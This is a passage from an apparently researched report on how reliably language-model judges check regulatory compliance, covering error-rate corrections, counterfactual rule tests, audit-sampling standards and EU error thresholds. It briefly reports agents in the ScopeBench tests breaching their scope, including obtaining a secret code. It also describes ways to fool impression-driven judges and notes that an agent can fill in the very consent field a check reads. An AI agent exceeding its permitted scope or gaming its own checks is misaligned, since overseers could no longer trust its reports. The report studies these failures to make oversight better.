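Caldwell and colleagues found no violations in 50 cleared runs and put the false-pass rate at zero. However, there could still be about 50 violations among all 882 cleared runs. The judge correctly reported about 238 violations, so its false-pass rate, the share of violations it clears, could be as high as 18%.

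### When error rates do not carry over

The same judge had a much higher false-alarm rate on an earlier set of 100 runs, where it flagged 9 of the 26 runs (35%) that most of the five annotators considered compliant. Chance may explain some of the difference from 9.5%, because 26 runs is a small sample. The earlier set also seems to have contained many disputed cases, since one or two annotators had reported a violation in eight of the nine flagged runs.

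A judge's error rates can depend on which model's answers it is marking. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large had a balanced accuracy of 69% on biology answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but 55% on those from Gemma 3 12B. On maths questions the figures were closer, at 76% and 70%. Fiedler shows that correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model is better.

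If a judge assesses large banks' polished documents more accurately than small retailers' notes, a regulator that uses a single pair of error rates for both industries could misidentify which one is less compliant.

The remedy is to label a random sample from each population the judge will assess, and to label a new one when the model, the instructions or the documents change. Pinterest sends a random part of each daily sample to human reviewers for this reason. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each group before using any correction shared between groups.

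### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Once the error rates are known, they can correct the judge's overall count. As in the precision formula, p is the true prevalence, and A and B are the judge's false-alarm and false-pass rates for whole cases. The share of all cases that it flags, f, consists of real violations and false alarms:

f = p × (1 − B) + (1 − p) × A

Collecting the terms with p gives f = A + p × (1 − A − B), and therefore:

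p = (f − A) / (1 − A − B)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Researchers often write it with sensitivity, which is 1 − B, and specificity, which is 1 − A.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, used it to estimate how many "skills" for AI agents have security weaknesses. Skills are downloadable packages of instructions and code. Their detector, which combines fixed rules with language models, flagged 26.1% of 31,132 skills. Two security researchers separately labelled 200 skills and settled their disagreements with a third. The detector caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills in this sample (82.5% sensitivity) and cleared 129 of the 137 sound ones (94.2% specificity). The correction gives:

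p = (0.261 − 0.058) / (1 − 0.058 − 0.175) = 0.265, or 26.5%

The count barely changes because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. At these rates, about 1,300 of the 8,126 flagged skills are not vulnerable, and about 1,400 vulnerable ones were missed. The correction adjusts the total but cannot identify which skills are wrongly labelled, so a regulator could use it to report how common violations are but not to decide whom to fine.

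Liu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 23.1% to 30.2%, but the counts in their sample imply a wider one, about 21.5% to 31.5%.

The same detector and sample would be almost useless if vulnerable skills were rare. If 1% of skills were vulnerable, the detector would flag about 6.6%, and the correction would subtract a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. But with only 137 sound skills in the sample, the false-alarm rate is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way, so the true prevalence could be from zero to about 6%. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues apply the correction only when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's bias becomes large enough to look like a real trend.

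The correction is also unstable when the judge is weak, because it divides by 1 − A − B, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The judge in *PROBE* had a false-alarm rate of 73% and a false-pass rate of 10%, so the divisor is about 0.17. An error of one percentage point in the share of flagged cases would shift the corrected prevalence by almost six points.

### Prediction-powered inference

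Prediction-powered inference starts from the experts' labels and uses the judge to adjust them. Experts label a random sample of the cases, and the judge assesses every case:

p = experts' rate in the sample + (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose a judge flags 11.2% of 10,000 files. Experts find violations in 2.2% of a random 500, and the judge flags 11.6% of the same 500. The sample seems to contain slightly too many suspicious files, so the estimated violation rate falls to 2.2% + (11.2% − 11.6%) = 1.8%.

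A tuned version multiplies the part in brackets by a number chosen to minimise the uncertainty. If the judge is useless, that number is close to zero and the estimate relies on the experts alone. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, in large random samples, even the untuned version is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect.

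The table applies their formulas to the 10,000 files, of which 2% contain a violation, and to the agent skills. It shows the approximate 95% margin of error with 500 random expert labels.

| Method | Files (2% prevalence) | Skills (26.5% prevalence) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' sample alone | ±1.2 points | ±3.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±3.3 points | ±3.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.7 points | ±2.7 points |
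| Tuned version | ±1.1 points | ±2.5 points |

Every method gives a better estimate for the skills than the experts' sample alone. But the judge hardly helps with the files, and two of the methods make that estimate much worse because they add noise from hundreds of false alarms.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction is better than using the same number of random expert labels alone. With unlimited verdicts from a judge whose error rates are both 5%, the correction is better only when prevalence is between about 6% and 94%. If both error rates are 1%, the range is about 1% to 99%. As a rough guide, violations must be more common than the judge's mistakes. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, was accurate enough for the correction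 to be better, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using 40 to 50 human labels for each pair of models. The tuned version gave 90% intervals about 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information.

The Rogan–Gladen correction is preferable when the expert labels come from a test set with a different prevalence. The judge of 100 notices, for example, had a false-alarm rate of 10% and a false-pass rate of 20%. In a test set where half of the notices contained violations, it would flag 45%, which is five points too few. Prediction-powered inference would add those five points to the 17% it flagged among the 100 notices and estimate a prevalence of 22%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.17 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 10%, which is the true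 prevalence. It works here because the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

So a regulator that can label a random sample of the files should generally use the tuned version. If it has only an older test set, or a test set with extra violations, it needs the Rogan–Gladen correction and some evidence that the error rates still hold. Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the labels between compliant and violating files to make that correction more precise. For the 10,000 files, their formula gives a ratio of about eight compliant files to each violating one, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate.

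If expert labels are very scarce, another option is to set limits on how inaccurate the judge could plausibly be and find the prevalence that best fits the data within those limits. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that this reduces the uncertainty but introduces a small bias.

### A judge that flagged nothing

No correction can help if a judge never reports a violation. Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering agent that had a built-in judge and a final pass-or-fail check on each conversation. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the final check caught two of them. In another, the check passed all 100 conversations, though reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects.

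When the flagged share f is zero, the Rogan–Gladen correction estimates prevalence at zero or less, whatever the true prevalence. If the check never flags anything, its sensitivity A is 0 and its specificity B is 1, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Only the human reviewers found that anything was wrong.

The language model had flagged many of the defects. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the final check passed all 220. That check ignored the model's scores and notes, and could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The scoring system also had no category for problems with the shopping cart or order confirmation, so the model filed 113 of 114 such notes under "brand voice".

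The failure was therefore mainly in how the company used the judge. If it had treated the notes as flags and had people check random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations, it could have estimated the defect rate. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the check might miss a smaller share of defects with real customers.

### A judge that flagged too much

*ScopeBench* has the opposite problem. Proven violations need no correction, so Caldwell and colleagues correct only the judge's verdicts on the other 1,213 runs. The judge flagged 27.3% of these, with a false-alarm rate of 9.5% and no false passes in the audit:

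(0.273 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.197

That is about 238 violations instead of 331. With the 227 proven violations included, the overall violation rate falls from 39% to 32%, and the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 falls from 30% to 23%.

With the false-alarm rate of 35% from the earlier set, the estimate of further violations would have been negative, and so treated as zero. That would be wrong, because in 46 of these runs the agent had obtained the secret code but not submitted it.

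The correction is less convincing for individual agents. The judge flagged 16 of the 172 unproven runs (9.3%) by Trinity Large Thinking, one of the weaker agents. This is slightly below the judge's average false-alarm rate, so the correction treats all 16 as mistakes. But 72% of the flagged runs in the audit were real violations, and at that rate about 12 of the 16 would be real. The correction assumes that the judge has the same false-alarm rate for every agent, while the estimate of 12 assumes that its flags are equally likely to be right for every agent. Flags are probably less likely to be right for an agent that the judge rarely flags, so the true number may be between 0 and 12. An expert would have to check Trinity's runs to find out.

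## Does a correct verdict show that the judge applied the rule?

A judge can reach the correct verdict without applying the rule. Suppose the rule gives a retailer three business days to tell customers that it has lost their card numbers, and the retailer takes four months. A judge that reports a violation agrees with the experts, but it might have reported the same violation if the rule had allowed six months, because four months of silence sounds like bad conduct. Agreement statistics such as kappa can't distinguish a judge that applied the rule from one that reacted only to how bad the conduct sounded.

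GPT-4o scored fairly well on AIReg-Bench even without the text of the AI Act, possibly because of cues in how the excerpts were written. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) showed in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* that these cues could be enough. They tested a simple program that looked only at which words each excerpt contained and never saw the Act. Given a random compliant excerpt and a random non-compliant one, it would rank them correctly about 96% of the time. High agreement with the experts on AIReg-Bench is therefore weak evidence that a judge applied the Act.

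### Changing the rule and keeping the case

The same researchers tested directly whether models use the rule in *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026). They gave five models almost 4,000 cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, including data protection, finance and health privacy. They then kept each case the same but deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another area, or negated it by turning "must" into "must not". They measured the share of verdicts that changed.

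| Model | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it | Changed when deleted | Changed when swapped | Changed when negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9% | 91.4% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.9% | 87.5% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 90.7% | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.3% | 91.6% | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 50.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

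The four general-purpose models were right 90% to 92% of the time, and two of them did slightly better without the rule. The strongest evidence comes from swapping the rules. A case about medical records will rarely breach a rule about cryptocurrency, so a judge that read the new rule should have withdrawn most of its reported violations. That would have changed roughly half of the verdicts, since about half of the cases were violations, but at most 12% changed.

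Llama Guard is a guard model, which screens text for harmful content. Its developers trained it on 14 fixed categories, such as violent crime, and the researchers put the regulatory rule where those categories normally go. The model answered "compliant" about 98% of the time, so its 51% accuracy mostly reflects the share of compliant cases. This result is a good reason not to use a content filter as a compliance judge, but it is weak evidence about models trained for compliance.

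The general-purpose models may not have needed the rule. The cases come from a collection based on enforcement records, and their wording often reveals the answer. In their other study, Sadhu and colleagues fitted a detector of positive and negative tone to film reviews, then applied it to the same collection. It ranked a compliant case above a violating one 91% of the time.

Sadhu and colleagues also say that models do track the rule where it changes the answer. For each general-purpose model, they selected the cases in which deleting the rule turned a right verdict into a wrong one (94 to 187 per model). Swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of the verdicts in these cases. The qualification is fair, but these figures are weaker evidence for it than they appear, because the researchers had selected cases with unstable verdicts. If the verdicts under the swapped rule had been unrelated to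 the original ones, about 67% to 72% would have changed anyway, and only Llama 3.1 8B clearly exceeded the rate expected for it. Negating the rule changed only 33% to 52% of the verdicts in these cases.

The prompt also cut each rule off after 300 characters, which may have removed the part that mattered. The result depends on the material as well. The same three changes altered 8% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on the compliance cases, but 32% when it checked statements against contract excerpts.

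### A test that general impressions cannot pass

For *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, the researchers wrote 200 sets of questions, each combining two rules with two cases. One set is about a bank that uses simplified checks on dormant accounts.

| | Retail account holding $2,500 | Institutional account holding $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule 1: allowed below $1,000 for retail, $5,000 for institutional** | Violation | Compliant |
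| **Rule 2: allowed below $5,000 for retail, $1,000 for institutional** | Compliant | Violation |

A judge that ignores the rule gives the same verdict for both cells in a column, so it gets exactly two of the four cells right. A judge that looks only at the rule also gets exactly two right. Judges may take this second shortcut, since *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the text of a criterion alone can help predict their verdicts.

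Llama 3.1 8B did not get all four cells right in any set when it had to answer in one word, but it did in about three-quarters of a sample of 40 sets when it could reason step by step first. The same model can therefore apply a rule or fail to, depending on whether it reasons first. *Verdict Without the Rule* used one-word answers throughout, which may explain part of its result.

The researchers also tested Latent Policy Guard, a small model designed to check text against any policy it receives. It picked out the relevant clause from a list 91% to 95% of the time. When they replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct, the model withdrew its reported violation in only 7% of cases. **So a judge can cite the right clause and still not apply it.** *Verdict Without the Rule* tested a prompt that made the models quote the relevant clause before answering. The prompt did not significantly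 improve any of them, and Qwen's accuracy fell by almost three points on the cases where no change to the rule had altered Llama 3.3 70B's verdict.

### Do newer judges use the rule?

Most of the models in those two studies are small or old. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested newer ones on records of AI agents at work, giving each judge a strict and a lenient version of the same safety policy. The judges clearly responded to the policy. Switching from the strict version to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and 515 of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe, as expected.

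Some judges also changed their verdicts when the policy's meaning stayed the same. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy without altering them changed 6% to 9% more verdicts than repeating the original prompt did. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge in the test, showed no such effect.

Sometimes the rule doesn't settle the answer. If a notice has to be both complete and brief, and nothing says which matters more, experts and a judge may agree on a verdict that the rule does not support. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave judges the exact results of two answers on five criteria. They told the judges to declare no winner if each answer was better on at least one criterion, and not to count which had won more criteria. Six models without step-by-step reasoning still chose a winner in 9% to 81% of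 such conflicts. When they chose the same answer regardless of the order, it was always the one that had won more criteria.

Better reasoning helps a judge follow a rule, but a judge can't use it to work out a priority that the rule's author never set. Models with reasoning broke the rule only twice in 9,720 attempts, but that test included a rule for conflicts. When the instructions didn't say how to weigh the criteria, GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model, chose a winner without stating its assumption in 30% of cases.

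### The same verdict for different reasons

An audit trail is a record that lets someone check later how an organisation reached a decision. When a language model is the judge, the trail usually includes the model's written reasons. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) tested whether those reasons stay the same when the model repeats a judgement.

Language models wrote 320 performance reviews and career statements for invented employees. Four language models, from an 8-billion-parameter model to Llama 3.1 405B, then judged each document 90 times at the setting that minimises randomness. They answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review had at most 200 words or whether its tone was constructive, and justified each answer.

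Shergadwala measured verdict stability by how often repeated runs gave the same answer. Reasoning stability was measured with a program that extracted the number, quotation or claim from each justification and grouped the ones that matched. The score is the largest group's share of all runs. If 18 of 90 justifications give the same word count and no other count appears more often, the score is 20%.

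The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but reasoning stability varied by rule. It was 99% for checking whether a review contained a specific phrase, 35% for checking whether a career statement felt "action-oriented", and 19% for checking the 200-word limit. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another, and pass the text both times.

Two runs can quote different verbs and both be right, so the low score for "action-oriented" is not necessarily a fault. But a text has only one correct word count, so at 19% stability, at least four-fifths of the word-count justifications must have given a wrong number or none.

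The study did not test accuracy, so some or all of the verdicts may have been correct. If a review must have at least 150 words, it passes whether the judge counts 185 or 192. The study also left out conditional rules, which are common in law and which model judges often get wrong. Still, Shergadwala is right to call the result a "corrupted" audit trail. A reviewer who reads "the text contains 185 words" will probably assume that the words were counted. Running the judge again and comparing only the verdicts would not reveal the problem.

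An auditor should therefore treat a judge's reasons as claims to check against the file. For the data-loss rule, that means opening the mailing record to see whether the 4,120 names are there. If the reasons include a number, ordinary code can usually verify it.

### Can a model tell which rules need judgement?

One possible safeguard is to have a model decide which questions a fixed check can settle and which need a judge. Rhodes tested this with four models on 832 conditions from six sources. The models' classifications agreed almost perfectly on clear examples (kappa of 0.92 to 0.99), but much less on conditions from the AI Act and guidance from FINRA, a US financial regulator (0.20 to 0.50). Of 231 such conditions, GPT-4o classified 41 as ones a fixed check could settle, and Llama 3.1 70B classified 145 that way.

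No model was reliably cautious. GPT-4o wrongly assigned a fixed check to only 1% of the regulatory conditions that needed judgement, but to 71% of such conditions in the rules for a working credit agent. The 71% is based on only 24 conditions, but the error rate rose for all four models. A newer reasoning model did even worse, at 92%.

Giving the models more detailed instructions and worked examples made them agree more often, but not reliably on the right answer. Where the new instructions produced unanimous agreement on regulatory conditions that had been in dispute, the models were right 58% of the time. Always answering "a fixed check will do" would have been right 75% of the time. (Another language model supplied most of the reference answers for the regulatory text, so these accuracy figures are approximate.)

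The agent's rules were misleading because they looked mechanical. One prohibited the agent from setting the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. Code can easily read that field, but the agent fills it in, so the check would only confirm the agent's own account. Rhodes therefore accepts a fixed check only if it reads records that the agent cannot write. The same applies to companies, so a line reading "all customers notified" in the retailer's file is much weaker evidence than a delivery log from the postal service.

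### Unusual rules and persuasive documents

A judge that relies on general notions of good conduct will do best on rules that match them. Suppose a new law prohibits links in data-loss notices because criminals send fake notices with harmful links. A bank's notice with a helpful link to its website looks like good practice, so the judge would pass it. If another law gives small shops 30 days to notify customers, the judge might wrongly fail a shop that took 20.

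In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked judges to mark answers to factual questions against a supplied reference answer, then replaced the reference with a false one. The judges often rejected answers that matched the false reference, although those answers should have passed. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell by 49 percentage points without step-by-step reasoning and by 14 with it.

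A strong reasoning model will probably handle an unusual rule much better than these older judges, but a regulator should not assume this from the model's accuracy on familiar rules. Models trained for one policy may be especially unreliable under another. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that image filters trained on a very strict or very lax policy did much worse under the other policies.

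A company can also exploit a judge that relies on impressions. If a confident, responsible tone makes a pass more likely, rewriting the document is cheaper than changing the conduct. Sadhu and colleagues tested this kind of exploitation on a detector they had built from a model's internal activity. The detector helped to pick out better answers, but adding text designed to fool it removed the whole benefit. That attack required access to the model's internals, but a company without it could still resubmit drafts until one passed.

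### A counterfactual test for an auditor

An auditor can test whether a judge uses the rule by changing the rule so that the correct verdict changes too. Suppose the retailer sent its notices five business days after the loss.

| Rule given to the judge | Correct verdict on the deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify within three business days | Not met |
| Notify within ten business days | Met |
| Notify no later than the third business day | Not met |
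| No deadline | Not applicable |

The first two rows are the main test. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters, counts such a pair as correct only if the model gets both verdicts right. A judge that always answers "not met" would therefore get half of the individual verdicts right but none of the pairs. Deleting the rule is a less informative test, since a judge that must answer yes or no has no correct answer once the rule is gone.

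The third row checks that the verdict stays the same when only the wording changes. The auditor must also run the original prompt several times to see how often the verdict changes without any rewording. Weng and colleagues found that rewording the policy changed 7% to 9% of GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts, but repeating the identical prompt already changed 6.8%. They also had three people confirm that each rewording kept the meaning. An auditor similarly needs lawyers to confirm that the rewordings keep the meaning and that the verdict treated as correct under each altered rule is right.

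The auditor also needs to run a version of the test on the document. If the auditor rewrites the retailer's file in a more polished tone without changing any facts, the verdict should stay the same. Changing only the mailing date from the fifth day to the second should change the verdict from "not met" to "met".

The cases should come from the files that the judge will assess, and the test should cover each important rule. When Weng and colleagues switched to a second policy, GPT-5.4 mini went from being the judge least affected by rewording to the one most affected. Numerical limits are the easiest rules to alter. For a word like "adequate", the auditor could write two definitions, one satisfied by advice to watch bank statements and another that also requires instructions for freezing credit. The auditor could then check whether the judge's verdict on the same notice follows the definition.

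## What error rates can regulatory checking tolerate?

The answer depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the evidence gives a probability q that a company has broken a rule. A regulator that reports a violation is wrong with probability 1 − q, and the mistake costs C_alarm. A regulator that reports nothing is wrong with probability q, and the mistake costs C_pass. Reporting is cheaper on average when q × C_pass is greater than (1 − q) × C_alarm, which gives the rule:

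report a violation when q > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_pass)

The threshold for reporting a violation depends on how much worse each mistake is than the right decision on the same case. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the usual standard in an American civil trial. If a false pass is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. PwC's auditors, who wanted to avoid false passes "at all costs", were in effect asking for a threshold of zero, at which the judge reports everything.

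### One judge, two uses

The judge checked 10,000 files, 200 of which contained a violation. It flagged 1,117 files, and 182 of those flags (16%) were correct.

Suppose first that a person reviews every flagged file, at a cost of €100, and that a missed violation does €5,000 of harm. A false alarm wastes €100, and a false pass costs €4,900, which is the harm minus the price of the review. A file is worth reviewing if its chance of containing a violation is above 100 / 5,000, or 2%, so a flag that is right 16% of the time is well worth following up. The reviews cost about €112,000 and prevent about €910,000 of harm. Without the judge, reviewing all 10,000 files would only break even, costing €1 million and preventing €1 million of harm.

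Suppose that each flag leads straight to a fine. A wrongly fined company loses €20,000 through the fine, legal fees and lost business, while a missed violation still costs €5,000. The threshold rises to 20,000 / 25,000, or 80%. The regulator would wrongly fine 935 companies, at a cost of €18.7 million, to prevent the same €910,000 of harm.

For 80% of its flags to be right, the judge could wrongly flag only about 45 of the 9,800 compliant files. That requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% on each of the 20 checks, compared with the 0.5% assumed in the example. Having someone review the flags before imposing a fine would usually be much easier than achieving that rate.

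The rule has some practical difficulties. A verdict of "not met" is not a probability, so the regulator has to estimate one, for example from how often similar flags turned out to be right. That estimate will be too high if the earlier flags came from a group of companies with more violations than the group being checked. How heavily to weigh each kind of error is also partly a political choice, since a wrongful fine hurts a company and a missed violation hurts its customers. The regulator must still meet the legal standard of proof, whatever the rule implies.

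### An error budget for each check

A regulator might instead set a direct limit on how many compliant companies fail, such as 5%. Under the all-or-nothing rule with 20 independent checks, (1 − a)^20 must then be at least 95%:

a = 1 − 0.95^(1/20) = 0.26%

The table gives the highest false-alarm rate per check for other limits and lengths of list.

| Compliant cases that may fail | 10 checks | 20 checks | 57 checks |
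|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 0.51% | 0.26% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 1.05% | 0.53% | 0.18% |

Dividing the overall limit by the number of checks gives nearly the same answer (5% / 20 = 0.25%), and that figure keeps the overall error rate within the limit even if the errors are not independent.

Few judges with published results come near these figures. The judge that attorneys checked for *Legal Research Bench* had a false-alarm rate of 10.3% per criterion, about 40 times the limit for 20 checks. DoXpert made one false alarm across 114 requirements that were met. If that was its true rate, and its errors were independent, it would still fail 16% of compliant files that each needed 20 checks.

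The checks can have different false-alarm rates within the same overall limit. If 19 of them have a rate of 0.1%, perhaps because ordinary code handles the dates and amounts, the twentieth can have a rate of 3.2%. A regulator could therefore allow most of the false alarms to come from the check on whether advice is "adequate".

False passes need a separate limit, which stays the same as the list grows because only one check can detect a single violation. To catch 95% of companies with one violation, and for the right reason, the judge needs a false-pass rate of at most 5% on each check, whether there are 20 checks or 57. If the target is 5% for both mistakes, the false-pass rate per check can therefore be about 20 times as high as the false-alarm rate on a list of 20.

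Testing whole files is the easiest way to find out whether a judge stays within its false-alarm limit. By the rule of three, showing that the false-alarm rate on a single check is at most 0.26% takes almost 1,200 met requirements without an error, and there are 20 checks to test. But if the judge passes 60 out of 60 randomly chosen compliant files, the regulator can be about 95% confident that it fails at most 5% of such files, regardless of how errors on different checks are related.

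### What auditors accept

Financial auditors have long used the same sample size. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, sets out how to test part of a company's records. Auditors can use it to test a control, an internal safeguard such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. A payment without evidence of approval is a deviation.

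The auditor first decides on a tolerable rate of deviations. The standard suggests 5% or less if the auditor plans to rely heavily on the control and has no other evidence that it works. It suggests 10% or more if there is other evidence or the auditor plans to rely on the control less. If the limit is 5% and a sample of 60 contains no deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. Two deviations may be too many, even though 2 out of 60 is only 3.3%, because a company with a true rate of 5% would produce two or fewer in 42% of such samples.

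These figures are examples, and the standard leaves the limit to the auditor's judgement. It can tolerate some deviations partly because they don't always cause harm. For example, a payment without a recorded approval may still be proper. When it takes several controls to reduce a risk, the auditor has to treat them as one procedure and evaluate their deviations together, which resembles the all-or-nothing rule.

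The PCAOB standard also treats the two kinds of wrong conclusion differently. An auditor who wrongly concludes that an account is misstated will ordinarily do more work and discover the mistake, so the audit is less efficient but still effective. An auditor who wrongly accepts the account may never discover the mistake. This is a good argument for tolerating more false alarms than false passes, but only if further work follows a false alarm, so it does not apply to an automatic fine.

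Manufacturers face a similar choice when they inspect samples from a batch of goods, a procedure that the ISO 2859 standards cover. Producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good batch, and consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad one. For example, an inspector might test 60 items to distinguish a good batch, with 0.5% defective items, from a bad one, with 5%.

| Rule for accepting the batch | Producer's risk | Consumer's risk |
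|---|---|---|
| No defects found | 26% | 5% |
| At most one defect found | 4% | 19% |

With the same sample, the inspector can lower one risk only by raising the other. Testing more items can reduce both.

### How other safeguards change the limit

An appendix to the PCAOB standard gives a simple model of how several safeguards work together:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the risk that a serious misstatement remains undetected after the audit. IR is the risk that one arises, CR is the risk that the company's controls miss it, AP is the risk that the auditor's broader procedures miss it, and TD is the risk that the detailed test misses it.

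In the standard's example, the auditor accepts an overall risk of 5% and assumes the worst for inherent risk (100%). The auditor puts the risk that internal controls miss a serious misstatement at 50%, and the risk that analytical procedures then miss it at 30%. The detailed test may therefore miss up to 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.3), or 33%, of serious misstatements. Without the controls and analytical procedures, it could miss only 5%.

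A regulator could use the same reasoning for a judge. A false-pass rate of 33% may be acceptable if customers' complaints and random inspections catch most of the violations that the judge misses, but it would be far too high if there were no further checks after a pass.

The multiplication assumes that the safeguards miss different violations. If a company checks its documents with the same language model as the regulator, both may overlook the same gap, and the second check may add almost nothing. The standard also states that its risk model leaves out some of the factors that determine each risk.

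### Tolerating violations is different from tolerating a bad checker

The 5% in audit sampling is a limit on deviations in the company's records, so it is no reason for an auditor to accept a judge that is wrong 5% of the time.

Suppose a company followed the approval rule for every payment, and a judge with a 5% false-alarm rate checks a sample of 60 payments. On average, the judge will report three deviations. It has an 81% chance of reporting at least two, the number that may lead the auditor to reject the control. A company with no real deviations would therefore probably fail a test designed to tolerate some.

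False passes make a company look more compliant than it is. If the judge misses half of all deviations and never raises a false alarm, a company with a true deviation rate of 10% appears to have a rate of 5%. A sample of 60 with no reported deviations then supports an upper limit of 10% on the true rate, rather than the 5% it would support if the judge caught every deviation.

Auditors call the risk of such mistakes nonsampling risk, because the mistakes can occur even when the auditor examines every item. The PCAOB standard sets no number for it. Under the wording in force until December 15, 2026, good planning, supervision and conduct can reduce this risk to a negligible level, and the appendix assumes that they have.

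That assumption is hard to defend for a language model without evidence of its error rates. A model can read every payment instead of a sample, which removes the sampling risk. All the remaining risk is the kind the standard treats as negligible, and reading more payments does not reduce it.

### The 2% threshold for the EU budget

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's finances, uses a 2% threshold to decide whether errors in spending are material, meaning large enough to influence the decisions of people who use the audit. According to its *Annual report on the EU budget* (2025), a payment counts as an error if it fails at least one requirement. The Court therefore applies an all-or-nothing rule to each payment but tolerates some error in the budget as a whole.

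One error involved a grant for a biogas plant in France. The recipient had skipped a required market consultation and given the construction contract to another company in its group. The plant is now in use, so the money was not necessarily wasted, but the payment broke the rules. Most errors are also not evidence of fraud. The auditors examined 812 transactions for 2024 and reported 19 cases of suspected fraud.

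The auditors estimated that 3.6% of spending that year should not have been paid. The rate was 5.2% for spending under complex rules, while simpler payments, such as salaries and direct aid to farmers, had no material level of error. *The devil in the details* (Apelblat, 2026) reports that the overall estimate rose to 3.8% for 2025 and that the auditors gave an adverse opinion on spending for the seventh year in a row.

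The 2% threshold leaves very little room for a checker's own mistakes. If all payments were the same size, and a judge caught every bad payment but wrongly flagged 2% of the sound ones, the measured error rate for 2025 would be 5.7% instead of 3.8%. In a year with no errors, the measured rate would be 2%, which is the threshold itself.

The European Commission and the Court of Auditors both use the 2% threshold, but they estimate the error differently and get different results. Apelblat calls this a constant source of disagreement between them and reports that the auditors regard the Commission's estimates as minimum figures. A regulator that uses a language model as a judge would need to decide in advance which human estimate the model has to match.

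### A duty to report errors, with no limit

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish reports on how they moderate content. Under Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a service that uses automated moderation must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" in these reports. Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform.

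The article requires services to disclose the error rate but does not cap it. A platform whose software was wrong half the time could meet this duty by disclosing that error rate.

"Rate of error" could also mean several things. For the judge that checked 10,000 files, all of these are error rates:

| Possible meaning | Rate |
|---|---|
| Share of all files with the wrong verdict | 9.5% |
| Share of compliant files flagged | 9.5% |
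| Share of violating files passed | 9.1% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 84% |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 0.2% |

A platform that reported the last figure would look 400 times as accurate as one that reported the share of wrong flags, even if both used the same software. The figures can therefore be used to compare platforms only if all of them measure the same thing on comparable content.

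The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) made a common set of reporting templates mandatory from July 2025. The largest platforms report twice a year and other services once a year. The first full calendar year under the templates is 2026, and services must publish their reports within two months of its end. The reports should eventually provide far more data on automated moderation, although moderating posts is a different task from checking whether a company complies with a law.

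**No regulator appears to have set a numerical limit on the error rates of language models that judge compliance.** Audit standards limit deviations in a company's records and the risk of an unrepresentative sample, and the Digital Services Act requires disclosure, but neither sets a minimum accuracy for these models.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer program to flag fraud in unemployment claims and assess penalties, even though its flags were unreliable. The program decided many cases with no human involvement. It was not a language model, but the agency used it as some might now use a language model to judge compliance.

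Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the fraud findings in a review of some of these cases were wrong, which was the first sign of the scale of the problem. The state then reviewed all the remaining cases in which people had not appealed, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

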